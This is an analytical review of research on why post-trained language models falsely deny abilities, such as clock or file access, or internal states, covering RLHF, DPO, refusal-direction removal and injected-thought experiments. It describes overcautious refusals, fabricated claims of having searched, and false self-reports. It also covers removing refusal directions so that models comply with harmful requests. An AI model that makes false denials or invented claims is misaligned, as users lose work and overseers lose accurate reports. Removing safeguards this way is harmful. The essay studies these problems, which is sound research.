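In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) changed the activations of a chat model. Adding one kind of signal made the model refuse questions about familiar people or things, while adding another made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. They had found these signals in the base model, before chat training. They suggest that chat training adapted an existing mechanism, so that recognising a name came to influence whether the model refuses.

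If they are right, post-training could cause false inability claims by making the default too strong, even with no safety examples. Training a model to admit ignorance could well do this. In the clock cases, the default might similarly be "I have no real-time access", which the description of the command line should switch off. But recognising a tool is different from recognising a name, and neither study shows that models handle tools this way.

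### What removing a direction can prove

If a model stops denying that it has a clock after researchers remove its refusal direction, the denial depended on that direction or on something else the removal disturbed. This would not show which part of training produced the denial, because removing a direction changes a finished model and does not rerun its training. Joad and colleagues note that earlier work found that refusal directions from chat models also affect base models, which suggests that later training strengthens signals that already exist.

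Removing refusal directions can also damage other abilities. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed them from four models that reason in writing before they answer. The models complied with more harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than in models without this reasoning. Their scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score. A damaged model might stop making a false denial because it has become worse at following the conversation.

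In these models, the written reasoning can also determine whether the model refuses. In one example, researchers varied the opening sentence of a model's reasoning about a request to teach identity theft. The model complied almost every time when the opening sentence had it trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, but always refused when the sentence noted that someone was asking how to commit it. Activations recorded at the end of the prompt cannot capture a decision that the model makes later, during its reasoning.

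As *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) shows, researchers also need to remove random directions for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin a reply to a harmful request with words of agreement, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Larger models were usually less likely to say they had intended these replies than replies they had written without interference. Removing the refusal direction from six models almost eliminated this difference. On its own, that result would suggest that the models relied on the refusal direction to recognise forced replies.

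The researchers then repeated the removal with ten random directions. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction reduced the difference by about as much as removing the refusal direction, so the original result is little evidence about refusal in particular. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a random direction left the difference near its original size, at 17.6 percentage points on average, while removing the refusal direction reduced it to 2.4, so the refusal direction clearly had a specific effect in that model. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points after either kind of removal, so a general test of ability would not have revealed the problem in Qwen. Experiments that remove refusal before asking models about thoughts injected into their activations need the same random-direction control.

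To test a false denial about a clock, researchers could give a model a working command line and record how often it denies having access to the time when either the refusal direction or one of ten random directions is removed. They would also need to repeat the test without the command line, when the denial is true. If the model ran `date` only when the refusal direction was removed, and still admitted that it could not tell the time when it had no command line, the refusal signal would probably be part of the cause. Repeating the test on matched training runs with and without safety examples could then show whether safety tuning had strengthened that signal.

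## Preference optimisation: how it could teach denials, and what experiments found

Preference optimisation could teach false denials even to a model that has seen no safety examples, if the people or programs comparing its replies preferred a denial to an attempt and could not tell whether the denial was true. The formulas for RLHF and DPO show how such a preference would change the model.

### From a comparison to a change in the model

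In RLHF, the reward model gives each reply a score, r. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version that Anthropic used for an early assistant. The gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If "I can't access files" scores 2 and an invented summary of a file scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the denial 73 per cent of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

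r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, including any instructions and list of tools, and y is the model's reply. The model gives that reply probability π(y | x), and gave it probability π₀(y | x) before RLHF began. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for differing from the original model. The average of the logarithm over the model's replies is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

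Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters preferring the higher-scoring response only 52.5 per cent of the time. A penalty this small would do little to stop a model from adopting a denial that raters clearly preferred.

DPO works directly from pairs of replies. Its loss for one pair is:

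L = −log σ(β[log π(y₊ | x) − log π₀(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x) + log π₀(y₋ | x)])

The preferred reply is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. π₀ is now the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger constant β makes the loss level off sooner, so training stops changing the model while it is still close to the reference. Training lowers L by making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

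Suppose x is a request to summarise notes.txt, sent to an assistant that cannot open files. The preferred reply is "I can't access files", and the rejected reply is a made-up summary. For simplicity, assume the model can give only these two replies, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

Before the first update, π and π₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Let s be log π(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x), which starts at log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −β(1 − σ). With β at 0.1, this is −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. Training moves s in the opposite direction, by the slope times a step size. A step size of 10, far larger than in practice, makes the effect of one update visible:

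s = −1.39 + 10 × 0.05 = −0.89

The probability of the denial rises from 20 to 29 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.668.

This update improves an assistant that has no file access. But neither formula has a term for whether a reply is true, and the file reader can affect training only through x. If every pair about files comes from a conversation without a file reader, nothing in those pairs teaches the model that the tool matters. A developer could teach this with a second pair, in which x lists a working file reader, the preferred reply is a correct summary, and the rejected reply is "I can't access files".

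### Would raters prefer a denial?

The argument that preference optimisation teaches false denials needs three premises:

1. Raters or reward models prefer cautious replies to attempts.
2. They cannot check whether an inability claimed in a reply is real.
3. The model carries the learned preference over to conversations in which it has the tool.

The best-known evidence of a preference for caution comes from Anthropic's work in 2022. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They thought a model could probably score very well on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies just by answering "I can't answer that". Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*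 described the earlier models as often evasive on sensitive subjects and gave the same sentence as a typical canned reply.

For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues showed raters two replies and had them pick the *more* harmful one. The raters had not exactly asked for evasion, but they would seldom pick a bare refusal, so refusals did well. A thoughtful explanation of why a request was harmful could do no better. For ordinary requests, separate comparisons rewarded the more helpful and honest reply.

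A reward model trained mainly on one of these two kinds of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so one trained for harmlessness tended to prefer the less helpful answer to an ordinary request. Training on both kinds largely solved the problem. A false denial about a clock would be a response to an ordinary request, so raters had good reason to mark it down.

A later Anthropic experiment came close to a matched comparison of the two mixtures. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) used a reward model based on an AI system's judgments. The language model became somewhat evasive after about 250 steps when the reward model's training data contained no comparisons about helpfulness, but not when the data included them. The researchers hypothesise that over-training without those comparisons caused the evasiveness, which fits the earlier account.

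Raters' instructions also matter. For the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, crowd workers were told to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two similarly harmless replies over the more evasive one. Under these instructions, the older RLHF models scored lower as their training went on, probably because they were becoming more evasive. The new models, trained on an AI system's preferences about harmlessness, were almost never evasive. They differed from the older models in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that preference training does not have to make a model evasive.

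Some evidence suggests that preference optimisation could teach the opposite error, by rewarding a model for claiming a search it never made. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of replies written by people, including a pair about how American presidential elections work. One reply said that it did not know and suggested Google. The other claimed to have done a Google search and gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. In all three of its confident mistakes on this test, it favoured an impressive but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. These three cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the misleading answers were unlike the model-written replies the reward model had learned from.

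Preference training can also reduce refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the same DPO training lowered refusals of harmful requests by 24 to 32 percentage points.

Reward models have changed since 2022, and none of these results comes from an audit of a current one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for harmless prompts that averages two scores, one from Skywork, a general reward model, and one from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether a reply is a refusal. Adding a refusal judge suggests that the researchers did not trust the general model to discourage refusals enough, but this is an inference from the design rather than a measurement of what Skywork prefers.

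The judge's instructions also rank refusals by severity from 1 to 5. A plain "can't" or "won't" is a 3, and a refusal that cites a policy is a 4. If the reward follows this scale, a model is penalised less for claiming to be unable than for citing a rule, whichever is true. Training could then replace false claims of prohibition with false claims of inability, without reducing the total number of false claims.

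Auditing a current reward model for this fault would be fairly simple. A tester could give it the same request for a file summary with and without a working file reader in the conversation, and compare its scores for a denial and a summary. It should score a correct summary above the denial when the file reader is available, and the denial above an invented summary when it isn't. A reward model that scored the denial higher in both cases would train the language model to ignore the tool.

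### Can raters check, and does the habit spread?

The claim that raters cannot check a stated inability is plausible when they see only text. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowd workers compared replies about 266 misconceptions. They saw the prompt and the replies, and the researchers told them not to check facts with outside sources. A rater working this way could not find out whether an assistant really lacked a calendar. The GPT-5-mini judge could not find out either, because its instructions give it a prompt and a reply but no record of the available tools.

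Whether this leads to an error depends on the assistant. Bai and colleagues asked raters to request help only with text-based tasks, so if their model said it couldn't open a file, it was probably right. Raters of a modern agent may see a full log of its tool calls. When a program rewards the agent only for completing the task, a false denial gets no reward, even if no person reads it.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, the October 2026 image study, provides more recent evidence on whether a learned preference for refusing spreads. The researchers trained the study's three models to refuse questions that the image cannot answer. They compared SFT with DPO and two related methods: ORPO, which combines imitation and preferences in one loss, and SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model. The table shows how often each version refused 900 unanswerable questions when the prompt had no instruction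 about refusing.

| Model | Before (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | ORPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

The two methods that include imitation raised refusal to at least 84 per cent in every model. DPO did so only in Qwen, and SimPO barely changed refusal rates. Training on comparisons alone may therefore teach refusal less reliably than training on examples. Every version of a model had the same starting point, but the methods need different settings, and the paper warns that the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

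None of these refusals was a false denial, because the images did not contain the answers. To check whether the models had started to refuse everything, the researchers also asked each version to describe 176 images. No version refused any of these requests, so each version's true refusal rate for them is probably below about 2 per cent. However, a request to describe a picture is very different from the trick questions used in training. An answerable question about the same detail would have been a harder test. Similarly, for an assistant that has learned to deny file access, a request to open a file is a harder test than a request for a poem.

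Preference training also produced replies that both refused and attempted an answer. These accounted for up to 24.1 per cent of Qwen's replies after DPO and up to 33.2 per cent of the smaller InternVL model's replies after ORPO.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

The closest matched experiments on preference training and models' false statements about themselves involve no tools. Researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. If it says no, they know the answer is false because they added the pattern. A wrong "no" is a false report about the model itself, though not quite a false denial, since the model is not declining any action. The trials without an added pattern, where "no" is correct, serve as the infeasible twins.

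Lindsey developed the test at Anthropic for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. The model succeeded only if it first said that it noticed a thought and then named the word.

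Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Most errors were therefore wrong denials. In one case Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model said it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Base models claimed fairly often to detect injected thoughts, but no more often when a thought had actually been injected, so post-training seems to matter. Lindsey also tested variants of Claude that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals. Some of the older variants did better than the released versions, which had been reluctant to take part, while others often reported thoughts that had not been injected. Each variant shared a base model with a released version, but its whole post-training process was different,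 with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty, so these comparisons can't show which part of post-training mattered.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) came much closer. The researchers first tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from Ai2. They measured discrimination as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. After SFT, discrimination was −11.5 percentage points, meaning the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when there was one. After DPO, it was +9.8 points, with almost no false alarms.

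Because those checkpoints also differ in their data, the researchers retrained the SFT checkpoint themselves. Each run used the same 5,000 preference pairs, drawn at random from OLMo's own data, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. None of the training was about injected thoughts.

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also compares the two replies | +14.3 |
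| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 |
| None (the SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected replies | −16.2 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

In these matched runs, standard DPO and SFT used the same preferred replies, but only DPO also compared them with rejected ones, so the 28-point difference comes from that comparison. The direction of the comparison also matters, because swapping pairs at random removed nearly all discrimination, and reversing them made the result worse than before training.

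The reported margins of error, 1.6 points for standard DPO and 3.6 for SFT on the preferred replies, are small compared with that gap, though they seem to reflect variation between tests rather than between repeated training runs. The result depends on β. DPO gave +14.4 points with β at 0.1 but −0.3 with β at 0.5. On the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, DPO gave −4.9 points with β at 0.1 and +4.6 at the best setting tried, compared with +38.2 for Google's released model.

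Safety data were not needed, since discrimination was still +11.5 points when all the safety pairs were removed from OLMo's DPO data. Training on safety pairs alone gave only +3.8. No other subject was necessary either, so learning to tell better replies from worse ones apparently improved the model's reports about itself, whatever the replies were about.

### How learned refusal hides true reports

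Other results in the same study suggest that refusal training had the opposite effect. The researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B and repeated the test with a weaker injection. Correct detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of trials in which the model also named the right word rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit blocks true reports along with false ones.

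A lower threshold for saying "yes" might explain the whole change. After the removal, d′ was z(0.638) − z(0.073), or about 1.8. The earlier d′ depends on the original model's false alarm rate, which was too low to measure. If that rate was 0.1 per cent, d′ was z(0.108) − z(0.001), or about 1.9, so the model had not become better at recognising an injection. If it was 1 per cent, d′ was only about 1.1, so the model had improved. In either case, the original model held back many reports that would have been true.

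The effect was specific to the refusal direction. The researchers repeated the experiment on five models with a simpler removal method. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly left discrimination unchanged or reduced it. Removing the refusal direction increased discrimination in all five models, by 14.6 to 58.2 points at the best setting. OLMo gained least, and its average gain at the weaker injection strength was close to zero.

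The researchers also tested whether preference data affect these denials. They gave five released models additional DPO on sets of about 1,000 pairs, changing only what the pairs were about between runs. In one set, the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the rejected reply was a standard denial of the form "As an LLM, I don't have...". In another, the preferred reply claimed only that something in the model played a similar role to a feeling. Of the three control sets, one rewarded emotional language, one rewarded tentative language, and one contained ordinary preference pairs.

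At the weaker injection strength, the pairs that claimed a similar role increased discrimination in all five models, and the pairs that affirmed internal states increased it in four. False alarms stayed near zero. Emotional language greatly increased false alarms, and tentative language had no effect. SFT on the same data did not work and often led models to report thoughts indiscriminately.

This is the most direct evidence that preference pairs can change how often a model wrongly denies something about itself, and it shows how little data may be needed. However, the researchers started with models that already made such denials and trained them to stop, so they did not show that pairs favouring denials had created the habit. They could test this by reversing the same pairs and using them to train an SFT checkpoint that does not yet deny having internal states.

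The researchers found features inside Gemma, which they called *gates*, that promote the answer "no" by default. When someone injects a thought, many other features respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". The main gate behaved this way much less clearly in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed it. The gate still worked after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

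This helps explain how post-training can both improve reports and suppress them. A default "no" that evidence can override prevents false alarms and makes a "yes" informative. A separate tendency to refuse strengthens that default, so weak evidence can no longer override it. The researchers also trained a single added vector to make Gemma report injections. This raised its detection rate on new words by about 75 points without any false alarms, so the model had evidently been able to detect far more than it reported.

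Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent with an injection and 0.2 per cent without. Yet the model's later layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded just before the output. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without.

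The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not train any model. Their results show that a denial can hide information the model has, but not where the denial came from.

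### Would the same happen with tools?

A model has to detect an injected thought from a disturbance in its own activations, whereas it can read about a tool such as a command line in its instructions, so it could be good at detecting injected thoughts and bad at recognising its tools, or the reverse. It can also try a tool to see whether it works, which it cannot do with an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* itself calls the setting highly artificial and leaves open whether the mechanism has any role in other reports.

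Denials of ability may also have a different origin from denials of feelings. Developers have reasons to train a model to say that it has no feelings, and its refusal direction may be closely tied to such statements. "I can't access files" might instead come from old training replies that were true when they were written. In that case, removing the refusal direction would do little to change it, and preference pairs about feelings would be irrelevant.

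Even if the result does carry over, better discrimination would not guarantee fewer false denials. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The released version made no false claims but, at the weaker injection strength, reported only 10.8 per cent of the real injections. Its reports became far more trustworthy, but it also said "no" to more real injections. In an assistant with tools, a similar change would mean fewer promises to set reminders when it can't, and possibly more denials that it has a clock when it does.

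Researchers could test this by asking each retrained OLMo version to read a file, with and without a working file reader. If standard DPO also improved discrimination on this task, false denials and false claims of access should both be rarer than after SFT on the preferred replies. If DPO only made the model say "no" more often, false denials would rise.

### Abstention from stage to stage

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how often models abstain from answering questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight. They counted any reply that withheld a definite answer as abstention, including "I don't know" and statements of uncertainty. To see when models learn to abstain, they tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B.

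Compared with the base model, the checkpoints after SFT and DPO abstained more often on most kinds of unanswerable question and also answered more of the answerable ones correctly, which does not fit a general drift towards denial. But on questions whose accompanying text lacked a necessary detail, abstention dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. Abstention then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The results were consistent in the 70-billion-parameter version.

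These are successive checkpoints, not matched runs, and the main measure covers only questions on which a model should abstain, though Kirichenko and colleagues report that when models abstained, they were usually right to do so. The automatic judge agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large changes but not small ones.

Training for reasoning had a similar effect to the last Tülu stage. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, often inventing the missing detail. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states register that a problem has no solution, but their answers do not reflect this. Information inside the model fails to stop it from answering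 here, just as it failed to overcome a default "no" in the injection tests.

A reward for correct final answers gives a model no credit for saying "I can't". If preference optimisation teaches false denials, a later round of training with this reward may remove some of them before anyone uses the model. It may also remove honest admissions of a limit. To measure the effect of preference optimisation, researchers therefore need to test the checkpoint from just before that round, which most commercial developers do not release.
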